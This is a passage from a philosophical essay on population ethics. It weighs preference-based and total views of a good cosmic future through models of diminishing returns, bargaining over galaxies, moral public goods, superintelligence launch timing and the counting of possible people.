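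The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly each person's returns diminish. If eight billion people shared 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get two and a half. By Bostrom's figures for computing power, that is enough to run about 10^37 human brains. To close the gap, Lucia would need to get nearly as much wellbeing from her share as 10^37 separate people could.

If her wellbeing grew with the square root of her resources, she would be about 3 × 10^18 times as well off as an ordinary happy person, but her efficiency would be only about 3 × 10^−19. More generally, if wellbeing grows as resources raised to a power a, her efficiency is (10^37)^(a−1), which is at least 0.5 only if a is above about 0.992. Even very slightly diminishing returns would therefore prevent existing people from closing the gap on their own.

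We don't know what returns would look like for minds that people could expand without limit. Today's billionaires are weak evidence because they can't buy a larger brain or an extra thousand years of life. But the returns would have to stay almost exactly proportional over 37 orders of magnitude, which seems a lot to expect.

A preference standard also gives Lucia a galaxy's worth of extra life only if she prefers it or would prefer it after reflection. Its being good for her isn't enough. If her preferences can be fully satisfied but her capacity for wellbeing has no such limit, there is a loss on the total view even among existing people.

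### When is a copy a new being?

Lucia could also use her galaxies to run copies of herself. A standard that counts only existing people can treat the whole project as part of her own life if every copy is Lucia. If every copy is a new being, its wellbeing counts only to the extent that Lucia or someone else wants it. The copies' wellbeing could therefore count fully or have no weight of its own, even though the computers would do the same thing in both cases.

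In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses cases of fission, in which one person divides into two, to raise a more general challenge. He argues that person-affecting views either imply versions of the conclusions people dislike in the total view, such as demands to make great sacrifices to create happy people, or are not very person-affecting.

He also sketches a shorter argument, which he has some sympathy for but doesn't rely on. Whether a person counts as already existing can depend on questions of personal identity. If we can settle those questions only by choosing a convention, it's hard to see how they could determine our obligations. The total view avoids this difficulty because it counts the copies' wellbeing whoever they are.

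A defender of the preference standard could avoid part of the difficulty by asking Lucia whether she cares about her copies' futures just as she cares about her own. If she does, the defender can count that wish without deciding whether the copies are her. The question is harder after a century, when one copy may have a family on Mars and no interest in anything Lucia once wanted. The defender must then decide whether this copy's wishes are those of a person who existed at the start, and any date at which the copy becomes somebody new seems arbitrary.

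### The shortfall on other views

The shortfall is so large on the total view because value there depends heavily on scale, which hardly matters on the average view. Suppose past lives have an average wellbeing of 20, lives in common-sense utopia 90, and lives in the best feasible future 100. If either future lasts long enough, its inhabitants vastly outnumber everyone before them, and the average over all lives approaches 90 or 100. Extinction leaves it at 20. On the average view, common-sense utopia therefore scores about (90 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.875. Filling the galaxies with new beings at 80 would make that future worse, lowering its score to about 0.75.

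Scale still matters on critical-level views, but they change which lives are worth creating. Suppose the resources around one star can support 10 billion people at a wellbeing of 8 or 40 billion at 3. On the total view, the larger population is better, with 120 billion units of wellbeing rather than 80 billion. With a critical level of 5, the smaller population is worth 30 billion and the larger one −80 billion, so it would be better to leave the star uninhabited than to create the larger one. A utopia around one star still achieves only a tiny fraction of the value of the best future, which would have equally good lives around every other star too.

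Much depends on the level of wellbeing at which adding a life is neutral. Bykvist (2007) observes that the Repugnant Conclusion is especially disturbing if this level corresponds to a mediocre life, and less so if it corresponds to a fairly good one. But a high level could make many happy digital minds count as a loss. In Forethought's example, people run such minds for one task and then shut them down. Even if the minds are happy throughout, their lifetime wellbeing may be below that level.

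On bounded views, value can't exceed some ceiling. How well common-sense utopia does on these views depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it limits the value of the whole universe, humanity may add only a tiny amount to an already vast total, since there are probably many other civilisations beyond our reach. Returns diminish over the whole range, but hardly at all over the small part that humanity can affect. If everything we could do would add one millionth to what exists elsewhere, our first galaxy and our last would be worth almost exactly the same. The view is then linear in practice, and the shortfall is again nearly 1.

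The shortfall is small only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for us to approach. Forethought thinks such views have serious problems. They can favour one prospect over another even when the other has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall value. They also have to specify how suffering affects the total.

One option is to give goods and bads separate limits. Suppose that common-sense utopia gets more than halfway to the limit on goods, and that bads work symmetrically. If a civilisation spreads across all 10^22 stars and one part in 10^22 of it is bad, it contains a star system's worth of bads, which is enough to eliminate more than half of the achievable value. On this view, leaving the galaxies empty could be wiser than filling them, because more good lives would add almost nothing, while a tiny proportion of miserable ones could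 eliminate most of the value.

The other option is to subtract bads from goods before applying the limit. A future can then contain a lot of suffering and still be mostly great, but this has strange implications when goods and bads balance. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled millions of galaxies of happiness, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great.

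### Averaging three views

Someone who is unsure which view is right might average across the views. Forethought gives a simplified example that assigns a probability of one third to each of three utilitarian views. The example uses 0.0001 for the unbounded view as a placeholder for a much smaller number.

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
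| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia averages (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.533, so it would narrowly count as a mostly-great future, with a shortfall of about 0.47.

But this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. Nothing in the views themselves requires this. Each view ranks gambles, and we can multiply all its numbers by ten without changing any of its rankings. Multiplying one view's numbers does change the average, however. If the difference is k times as important on the unbounded view as on each bounded view, the average becomes

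(0.0001k + 0.8 + 0.8) / (k + 2).

This is 0.533 when k = 1, falls below 0.5 once k is slightly above 1.2, and is about 0.13 when k = 10.

Forethought suggests comparing the views in pairs. On both the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, additional suffering is equally bad however much there already is, so we might suppose that the worst feasible future is equally bad on both. That future is −1 in the unbounded view's column and −10,000 in the other, so we multiply the unbounded view's numbers by 10,000. We might also suppose that the difference between extinction and the upper limit is the same on both bounded views. Then k is 10,000, and common-sense utopia scores about 0.00026.

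Changing the probabilities matters much less than changing the scale. If k is 10,000, common-sense utopia still has a value of only about 0.008 when the unbounded view has a probability of 1 per cent and the rest is divided between the bounded views.

The scale also affects whether a safe or an ambitious option is better. Forethought compares a safe option, with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance each of eutopia and extinction, to an ambitious one, with a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of dystopia. If we treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, the safe option scores 0.53 under equal stakes and the ambitious one scores about −333, far worse than extinction. On the pairwise scale, the ambitious option is about ten times as good as the safe one.

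The history of astronomy provides a good argument against equal stakes. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always scores 1, this discovery should have made a planet of happy people less than a billionth as important as before on the unbounded view, while hardly changing its importance on a view with a low ceiling. It seems absurd that learning there is more to gain should make us care less about the view on which the gain matters.

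But the pairwise scale lets an improbable view dominate the result just because it assigns larger values, which many people will find equally hard to accept. Forethought draws no strong conclusion about which scale is right, though it thinks the most plausible ones give the unbounded view more weight than equal stakes do. The average of 0.533 is therefore poor evidence that common-sense utopia is good enough.

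### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence shows what leaving out new beings can do to a decision. In its basic model, the 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence are roughly global life expectancy minus the median age, and the 1,400 years with it assume that people keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about 0.07 per cent a year. If life after the launch is also q times as good, launching immediately beats never launching when the risk of killing everyone is below

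1 − 40 / (1,400q).

Bostrom also considers a less optimistic case, in which superintelligence extends life expectancy only to 60 years. The highest tolerable risks are:

| Quality of life after launch | 1,400 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The total view need not be more cautious about this choice, even though these figures look reckless from the standpoint of future generations. If never launching meant that humanity stayed on Earth until it died out, an even higher risk could be acceptable on the total view for a chance to reach the stars. The two standards differ most when waiting is possible.

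In the paper's simplest timing model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, existing people do best if the launch comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 per cent. Waiting another year would reduce it by nearly 2 percentage points, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die in that time, each losing an 81 per cent chance of a much longer life, so the gain and the loss would roughly cancel.

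On the total view, if the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses only about a billionth of it. Waiting is worthwhile until another year would reduce the risk by less than that, which takes about 170 years at the same rate of progress. Nobody should take this number literally, since research wouldn't progress so steadily and other dangers would make a long wait less attractive. But the difference between 9 years and 170 comes entirely from whose lives count. Without major advances in medicine, everyone now alive would die during the longer wait.

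Bostrom's more detailed models add discounting, diminishing value of extra years, and faster safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. In these models, the best course is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom cautions that the models leave out preferences existing people may have about future generations, that nobody controls the timing, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He therefore says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

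These caveats didn't satisfy Haggstrom, who thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom's main complaint is that Bostrom's paper counts existing people's wellbeing but largely ignores their preferences. Haggstrom cares about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

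In the online discussion, Bostrom replied to a critic that people's concern for their children favours waiting, but concern for their parents favours hurrying. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. Another commenter argued that including most people's preferences would change little, because they care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, as falling birth rates suggest.

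We can test this by adding a preference for humanity's survival to the basic model. Suppose a typical person values that survival as much as W extra years of her own life, and humanity is certain to survive if nobody launches. If she values the longer life as much as L ordinary years, she should accept a launch only if the risk is below (L − 40) / (L + W).

| Value of humanity's survival (W) | Every extra year counts fully (L = 1,400) | 1,400 years are worth twice as much as 40 (L = 80) |
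|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 50% |
| 40 years | 94.4% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 years | 56.7% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 years | 11.9% | 0.4% |

If every extra year counts fully, someone who cares about humanity's survival as much as her own remaining 40 years would still accept a risk of 94 per cent. The commenter is right that moderate concern for the future changes little in that case. But Haggstrom's doubt about how much people want to live to 1,000 matters a great deal. If 1,400 years are worth only twice as much to her as 40, the highest risk she would accept falls to 50 per cent without any concern for humanity, and to below 4 per cent with a strong wish for humanity to survive. A standard that counts only existing people can therefore be quite cautious about extinction while giving no weight to how many new beings come afterwards, because a small surviving population may satisfy the wish for humanity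 to continue.

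## Could bargains among existing people close the gap?

A defender of the preference standard can reply that these figures leave out trade. If most people have satiable wants, they would lose almost nothing by giving up galaxies they will never use. Those galaxies could go to the few people who want vast numbers of flourishing beings to exist. The preference standard would rank this outcome highly because existing people would get nearly everything they want, and the total view would also rank it highly.

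Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a bargain between a majority with common-sense values and a smaller group that holds the total view. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the minority gets all the other reachable galaxies. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, the minority gives up one twenty-billionth of what it wanted. Shulman and Bostrom described a similar compromise in 2020, in which 99.99 per cent of resources go to the digital minds that gain the most wellbeing from them and 0.01 per cent go to humans. They estimated that this would be about 99.99 per cent as good as possible on the total view, and that ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything.

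The minority could start out very small. A rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them while owning a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, people who care about our own solar system could sell their claims on distant galaxies to people who don't mind where their resources are, and cautious people could sell their claims on galaxies that aliens may already occupy.

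MacAskill considers trade and compromise the most likely route to a near-best future. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Arguments about trade and compromise helped raise his estimate, but only to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### A bargain between Lucia and Leo

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay about dividing the cosmos between different values, works through a simple bargain. Suppose Lucia cares mostly about resources near Earth, while Leo cares mostly about distant ones, where he wants to create new lives. If Leo gets a share x of the nearby resources and a share y of the distant ones, their utilities are

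Lucia: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

Leo: x + 100y

| Division | Lucia | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Lucia gets everything nearby, Leo everything distant | 100 | 100 |
| Leo gets everything nearby, Lucia everything distant | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Lucia and Leo would each get half of everything without a deal. If Lucia instead keeps what is nearby and Leo takes the rest, each gains 49.5. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics, selects this division because it maximises the product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same proportion of the largest gain each could get, also selects it.

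The example gives the two sides equal power, but people like Leo may be rare. Suppose that without a deal he would control only a small share of both kinds of resources. With the same utilities, the Nash solution gives him these shares of the distant ones:

| Leo's share without a deal | Distant resources after the deal |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0% | 0% |

Leo can trade a few of his nearby resources for many distant ones because one per cent of the nearby resources is worth 1 to Lucia, as much as all the distant resources together. If Leo and Lucia each valued their favourite resources a million times as much as the others, Leo would need only about two millionths of everything to end up with all the distant galaxies. He would still get none of them if he had nothing to trade.

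The essay puts the chance of something like this division at about 5 per cent, which it gets by multiplying four estimates: a 75 per cent chance that resources go to whoever values them most, 50 per cent that both kinds of values have comparable influence, 45 per cent that they still want different resources when the division takes place, and 30 per cent that the division lasts. The essay calls this multiplication naive, and the figures are only guesses, but the low figure for persistence seems reasonable for an agreement that has to last billions of years.

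Lucia may also want more than she seems to. She might tell an AI system to make her as much money as possible, and it might then compete for distant galaxies that she has no use for. She might also want to own more than her neighbour, which no fixed amount can guarantee. But according to the essay, status depends more on owning scarce and expensive things, which would mostly be near Earth, and rivals have a reason to call off a contest that leaves their ranking unchanged. Lucia could also come to care about distant lives after knowing digital minds for a long time. That would spoil the trade with Leo, but it would hardly matter on the total view if she then used her galaxies as he would have.

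Sometimes two groups want incompatible things in the same place. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If they fight and each has an even chance of a total victory worth 100, each can expect 50. If they instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care about least, the outcome might be worth about 60 to each group. Such deals are harder when people regard something as sacred, because offering them money can make them less willing to compromise. People who want to leave every galaxy untouched would be especially hard for Leo to bargain with, because they care about every galaxy, however distant.

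### A good that everyone wants a little

Leo's trade depends on some people caring a great deal about distant flourishing. Another kind of bargain could work even if nobody cares very much, as long as nearly everyone cares a little. Forethought's 2026 article *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Each of them benefits no matter who pays for it, but usually none values it enough to pay for it alone.

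In the article's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulated copies of themselves or with flourishing civilisations that everybody values. To each owner, a galaxy of her own copies is worth 1,000, a galaxy of flourishing civilisations is worth 1, and other people's copies are worth almost nothing. Acting alone, she creates copies. But if all million owners agree to create flourishing civilisations, each gets an outcome worth 1,000,000 to her, a thousand times the value of her own copies. On this account, fairly selfish people could fill every galaxy with flourishing lives without becoming any less selfish.

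The article also gives a more detailed model with ten billion people and $100 trillion. Everyone divides her money between basic goods for herself (x), copies of herself (y) and shared flourishing. Her utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g,

where g is what everyone together spends on shared flourishing. A unit of each good costs $1.

| | Basic goods | Copies | Shared flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
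| One person controls all the money | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people with equal shares, each deciding alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people with equal shares, deciding together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Basic goods have diminishing returns. Once someone has spent $400 on them, another dollar adds less to her utility than the 0.025 she would get by spending it on copies. A dollar spent on shared flourishing adds only 5 × 10^−12, so she spends nothing on it when acting alone. But if all ten billion people agree to contribute a dollar each, her utility rises by 0.05, twice what a dollar spent on copies adds. Everyone therefore spends $100 on basic goods and the remaining $9,900 on shared flourishing, which raises each person's utility from 260 to 505.

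The bargain works only if at least five billion people take part, because a dollar of copies is worth five billion times as much to each person as a dollar of shared flourishing. If four billion people took part, contributing a dollar each would add only 0.02 to everyone's utility, less than each would gain from a dollar of copies, so they would all buy copies. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

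The model also assumes that people always want more shared flourishing, however much already exists. If most people would be content with a few million happy strangers, as the surveys give some reason to think, they would jointly fund that many and then stop.

People may also agree to fund projects other than those the total view favours. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar spent on her own copies at 1, on her nation at 0.01, and on flourishing in general at 0.0001. If she pools money with a billion fellow nationalists to fund their nation, she gets 10 million in value for each dollar she contributes. If she pools it with all ten billion people to fund flourishing in general, she gets only 1 million, so she prefers the national project. Other bargains might fund enormous nature reserves, or societies of human-like minds even when other kinds of minds could flourish on far fewer resources.

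### Free riding

In the model, everyone gains if all ten billion people pay, but each person gains even more if only the others do. Someone who keeps her money can spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies, while the shared flourishing shrinks by only one ten-billionth. Her utility rises from 505 to 755. If everybody reasons this way, nobody pays and everyone's utility stays at 260.

Leo and Lucia avoid this problem because Leo gets the distant galaxies only if he gives Lucia something in return. But nobody can withhold the existence of a flourishing civilisation from people who contributed nothing to it.

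Voluntary assurance contracts, in which people promise to pay only if enough others promise too, may not close the gap. If a contract requires everyone to sign, one stubborn or careless person can ruin it, but if it requires only 90 per cent, people are tempted to leave the signing to others.

Forethought estimated how often such contracts would succeed if people decided independently whether to sign. In one case, 1,000 people value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1 per cent of a dollar spent on themselves, and the contract takes effect if 900 of them agree to pay $1. Each signer would then get a benefit worth $9. In equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1 per cent, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 per cent,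 it succeeds 0.001 per cent of the time, even though each signer would get a benefit worth $900 for $1.

Paying signers a small sum if the contract fails doesn't help much, because people are tempted to stay out when it succeeds. Future technology could make free riding easier. Someone who expects an organiser to propose a contract could alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about the shared good. The organiser would then leave her out, and others would pay for what she originally wanted. The organiser could announce in advance that the contract will include everyone who has ever cared about the good, but then the organiser and the would-be free rider each have a reason to commit first.

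Governments solve the problem today by taxing people. Forethought thinks the best approach is still to spread power widely and have a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. The drawback is that people also have to pay for goods they don't care about.

A much more speculative solution is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents we can never contact who reason much as we do. Someone's choice to fund shared flourishing or to free ride is then evidence that those agents choose the same way. On this reasoning, even a dictator has a strong incentive to fund shared flourishing. But this works only for people who treat the evidence their choices provide as a reason to act, and Forethought's researchers disagree about how large the effect would be.

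### When a lower price changes nothing

In the model, people fund shared flourishing because acting together makes it ten billion times cheaper for each of them. But donors today who learn that charities achieve far more per dollar than they had thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. If people devote a fixed share of their resources to moral aims regardless of what it can buy, neither coordination nor a wider distribution of wealth will raise that share.

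Billionaires' giving offers some idea of how large the gap might be. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that yield. If future people put 6 per cent of all galaxies to the best possible use and the rest had no value on the total view, the gap would be 94 per cent of the possible value. The 6 per cent figure is generous, because philanthropy goes to many causes besides creating new lives.

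### Rivals for the same galaxies

The trade between Lucia and Leo works because they want different things. Leo would find it much harder to trade with someone who wants to collect as many galaxies as possible. Self-interested preferences can also be linear. For example, someone might want two thousand blissful copies of herself twice as much as one thousand. As people get richer, they satisfy their other wants first, so linear preferences of every kind would come to determine most of their spending.

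Two groups with linear preferences can still gain from trade if the same resources can satisfy both. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they could together create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. But if two people each control a galaxy, even a perfect combination would only roughly double what each of them gets. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred different groups at once.

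Having similar values doesn't necessarily make bargaining easier. Two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. People who hold the total view could have the same difficulty, because they may disagree about which experiences are best or which physical structures produce them with the fewest resources. At cosmic scale, even a small disagreement could leave each of them seeing little value in how the other uses their galaxies.

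Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about one in 100 of the people with approximately linear preferences. Suppose the satiable majority sells its distant claims in equal amounts to everyone with approximately linear preferences, and these buyers can't gain by trading with each other. The altruists would then end up with 1 per cent of the distant galaxies, so the shortfall would be at least 99 per cent.

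The timing of the bargain therefore matters. People who still want better houses and medicine might happily trade a claim on remote galaxies for them. Once they have all the houses and medicine they could want, more galaxies may be the only thing left to offer them.

Some people might not want to bargain at all. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so a 50% chance of getting everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

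### Threats

Bargaining can also leave one side worse off than if the two had never met. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well, and if he refuses, Alice may carry out the threat to protect her reputation.

Carrying out threats wastes resources and, more seriously, does harm. Suppose people put 90 per cent of all resources to the best use and spend 10 per cent on carrying out threats. If a unit of resources can produce as much bad as good, the total is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the future is still mostly great. If it can produce ten times as much bad as good, the total is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is worse than extinction.

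Scrupulous people are in a weak position when bargaining involves threats, because they care about what happens to others and may be unwilling to make threats themselves. Coordination doesn't remove the danger, since a group organised around shared goals may be easier to threaten with something all its members hate. It isn't clear that every side would agree to laws that prevent threats. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because writing about threats could make them more likely.

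### Who holds power, and who gets there first

If only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them wants to create vast numbers of flourishing beings. In the model with three goods, a single ruler spends nothing on shared flourishing. But distributing power widely doesn't always help. If personal wants are limited and people can't coordinate, a single ruler might quickly satisfy her own wants and spend the rest on shared goods, whereas ten billion people would each satisfy their own wants first.

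Democracies can fail in a different way, because a majority may ban something that it doesn't value but a minority values highly. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelics in most rich countries. A hedonist might think these laws ban the best goods money can buy. Many Americans say they support a ban on digital minds with experiences. Such a ban could prevent Leo from creating them even in galaxies nobody else wants.

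The bargain also requires people to own distant galaxies before anyone reaches them. If whoever arrives first can keep a galaxy, Lucia has no claim to sell, and Leo has to race everyone else. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that such a race could use up the energy of entire stars to launch faster probes, and would favour groups that care only about acquiring more. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore recommends delaying decisions about space governance, as well as preventing any autocracy after human-level AI arrives.

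Deals across such distances are also hard to enforce. In the nightwatchman essay, Earl on Earth agrees to fill some computers with blissful minds if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. From a distance, the computers look the same whatever they run, so Earl can't easily tell whether Andy is cheating. Even if he could, news of the cheating would take about two million years to reach him, and he would have kept his side of the deal in the meantime. Tomasik calculates that a parliament at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster would need 110 million years for each round of decisions, so he thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before anyone sets out.

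The essay's proposed remedy is to put a superintelligent guardian on every probe, with enough power over the new colony to enforce property rights and, if the parties choose, their contracts. The guardian might also collect taxes to fund shared goods. Such guardians could make Leo's bargain last, but a mistake in their rules could last just as long, and if they all had the same flaw, no colony could stop them.

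Even with secure property rights, it would be hard to decide whether people should be allowed to sell their claims on cosmic resources. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, ends with people owning such claims and some buying up other people's galaxies. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that this would make today's differences in wealth permanent, and notes that we don't have to make these claims tradable. But the rule that allows a billionaire to collect galaxies also allows Leo to buy them from Lucia. If nobody can sell a galaxy, people who want to create new lives can use only their own shares, unless they can persuade others to help.

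### If nobody wants new lives for their own sake

None of these bargains would fill the galaxies with flourishing beings if nobody wanted such beings to exist. People might still create some for other reasons, for instance as companions or workers. *Convergence and Compromise* compares two people who buy books. One wants to own as many as possible and the other finds it useful to be well read, so the first will end up with far more books. Similarly, people who create minds for their usefulness will probably create far fewer than people who value the minds' lives, and have less reason to make those lives good.

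The number of people like Leo could grow. Patient people who want to help future generations tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth might rise. But people who patiently save for monuments to themselves would gain in the same way. The growth may also come too late if the division takes place early.

### Would success vindicate the standard?

Suppose two civilisations are alike except that in the first, 2 per cent of people hold the total view and control 2 per cent of resources. Everyone else in both civilisations is like Lucia. In the first, the minority buys all the distant galaxies and fills them with flourishing lives. In the second, the galaxies stay empty and nobody minds. Both civilisations rank highly on the preference standard, but only the first does on the total view.

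The bargain works in the first civilisation because some people already hold the total view. If the same 2 per cent had wanted galaxies full of statues, the preference standard would have favoured statues just as strongly. So a successful bargain would show that the standard can produce a good result according to the total view when enough people want that result, but not that their wishes make it good.

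A defender can answer that a standard for a whole society shouldn't presuppose any one theory of value. It should let people act on their own theories, and anyone who thinks the galaxies ought to be full can try to persuade the others. This is a good reason to like the bargain, especially for people unsure which theory is right, and Shulman and Bostrom recommend their compromise partly as a hedge against moral error. But hedging means giving weight to the possibility that new lives are valuable whether or not anyone wants them. That possibility is also a reason to set some galaxies aside for new lives in the second civilisation, where no existing person asks for it.

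Even when someone wants new lives to be created, a preference standard can favour a different outcome from the one bargaining would produce. If Leo starts with nothing, he gets nothing by bargaining. But if we can compare utilities between people, giving him all the distant resources raises the sum of his utility and Lucia's from 101 to 200, so a standard that adds up preferences favours a transfer that no bargain would produce. A standard that counts only personal preferences gives Leo's wish no weight. If he had anything to sell, he could still buy galaxies and fill them with new lives, but that would be a result of his trade, not of the standard.

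## Counting the preferences of beings who do not exist yet

If nobody alive wants new lives for their own sake, bargaining won't produce them for that reason. A preference standard could still favour creating new beings if it counted the preferences they would have. Fehige and Wessels explain that possible preferences are hard to ignore because some choices affect which preferences will ever exist, as well as which ones people satisfy.

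Suppose an engineer can create one happy digital mind. Over its life it would have satisfied preferences with a combined strength of 8 and frustrated ones with a combined strength of 2, so its wellbeing would be 8 − 2 = 6. Running it takes computing power that existing people would like to use for something else, which lowers their total wellbeing by 2, and none of them cares whether the mind exists. Creating it is worth −2 if only existing people count, but 6 − 2 = 4 on the total view. Only some ways of counting the mind's own preferences give the engineer a reason to create it.

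### Counting beings once they exist

The most modest rule gives a being's preferences full weight from the moment it exists. Once the engineer has created the mind, if it wants to go on living, she can't delete it just because someone wants the computing power back. But while she is still deciding whether to create it, there is no mind whose preferences could count, so creating it is worth −2 and the shortfall remains. The rule may even discourage creation, because knowing they will have to treat a new mind as an equal gives people another reason not to make one.

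The rule also does nothing to stop her from creating a miserable mind. If the mind's wellbeing would be −6 and existing people would gain 2 from its work, creating it is worth 2 at the time of the decision. Actualism would count the mind if she creates it, but the verdict then depends on what she does:

| | If she creates the mind | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Value of creating a miserable mind | −6 + 2 = −4, so she was wrong to create it | 2, so she was wrong not to |
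| Value of creating a happy mind | 6 − 2 = 4, so she was right to create it | −2, so she was right not to |

She does wrong whatever she chooses if the mind would be miserable, and right whatever she chooses if it would be happy. Caspar Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, rejects actualism because of consequences like these, where an act's moral status can depend on whether someone performs it. Under actualism, a civilisation can act rightly whether it fills the galaxies with happy minds or leaves them empty, so the view doesn't help it choose.

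Davies (1984), in *The Conception of Possible People*, judges each option by the interests of those who would exist if we chose it. On this view, conceiving a child who would only suffer is wrong, because the child would have an interest in not existing, while creating a happy child is morally neutral. He supports this by comparing it to keeping a child alive, which is wrong if the child suffers intolerably and not wrong if the child is happy. But letting a happy child die would be terrible, so we have a reason to keep the child alive. If creating a life is like continuing one, the comparison suggests that we have a reason to create happy lives too.

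Counting future misery but not future happiness also leads to bad choices about ordinary policy. *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* (Arrhenius, 2003) describes a hypothetical country choosing an energy policy that would make its present inhabitants slightly better off. The people who live there later would have lives barely worth living, whereas without the policy different people would live there and have very good lives. Nobody is miserable in either case, so if happy new lives count for nothing, the country should adopt the policy for the small gain to its present inhabitants.

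### Adding up satisfaction over everyone who ever lives

A broader rule adds up the satisfied preferences of everyone who ever lives, whoever they turn out to be. Unlike P-efficiency, it allows the new mind's gain to outweigh a loss to existing people, so creating the mind is worth 4. If preference satisfaction is what makes a life go well, this rule is the total view, and any shortfall in a civilisation that followed it would come only from its mistakes.

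The rule needs a zero point, a level of satisfaction above which a life adds value and below which it subtracts value. With a fixed population, the choice of zero point doesn't affect how outcomes rank, because adding 10 to everyone's utility raises every outcome's total by the same amount. But suppose we compare ten people at utility 5 with eleven people at utility 4. The totals are 50 and 44, so the smaller population is better. If we add 10 to each person's utility, the totals become 150 and 154, so the larger population is better. Nobody's preferences have changed, because each person still has higher utility in the outcomes they prefer.

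We can't use the mind's own choices to set the zero point, above which a life is good enough to be worth starting. Its choices might show that it is indifferent between its actual life, with satisfactions of 8 and frustrations of 2, and a life with satisfactions of 6 and no frustrations. We could infer from that how it weighs satisfactions against frustrations, but not whether either life is above zero. Antifrustrationists would say that neither life is better than no life.

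The economist Partha Dasgupta, quoted in *The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015), says that comparing a life with never existing makes no sense, because the unborn aren't a class of people and "not being born" isn't a state with any level of wellbeing. If he is right, we can't define zero as the level at which living is exactly as good for someone as never existing. We have to judge the life from within instead, for instance by asking whether its good parts make up for its bad ones. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about which lives are good. A person's wish to go on living doesn't settle whether her life is above zero either, since she can badly want another year and still think that her life as a whole wasn't worth starting.

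### Hare's argument from being glad to be alive

R. M. Hare, the philosopher whose theory Singer once relied on, tried to derive duties to possible people from the Golden Rule. Hare (1975) made the argument in *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. We should do to others as we wish them to do to us.
2. The tense can't matter morally, so we should also do to others as we wish they had done to us.
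3. It can't matter whether they actually did it, so we should do to others what we are glad they did to us.
4. Most of us are glad that our parents conceived us and that nobody ended the pregnancy.
5. Other things being equal, we should therefore do the same for anyone who would be glad to be alive.

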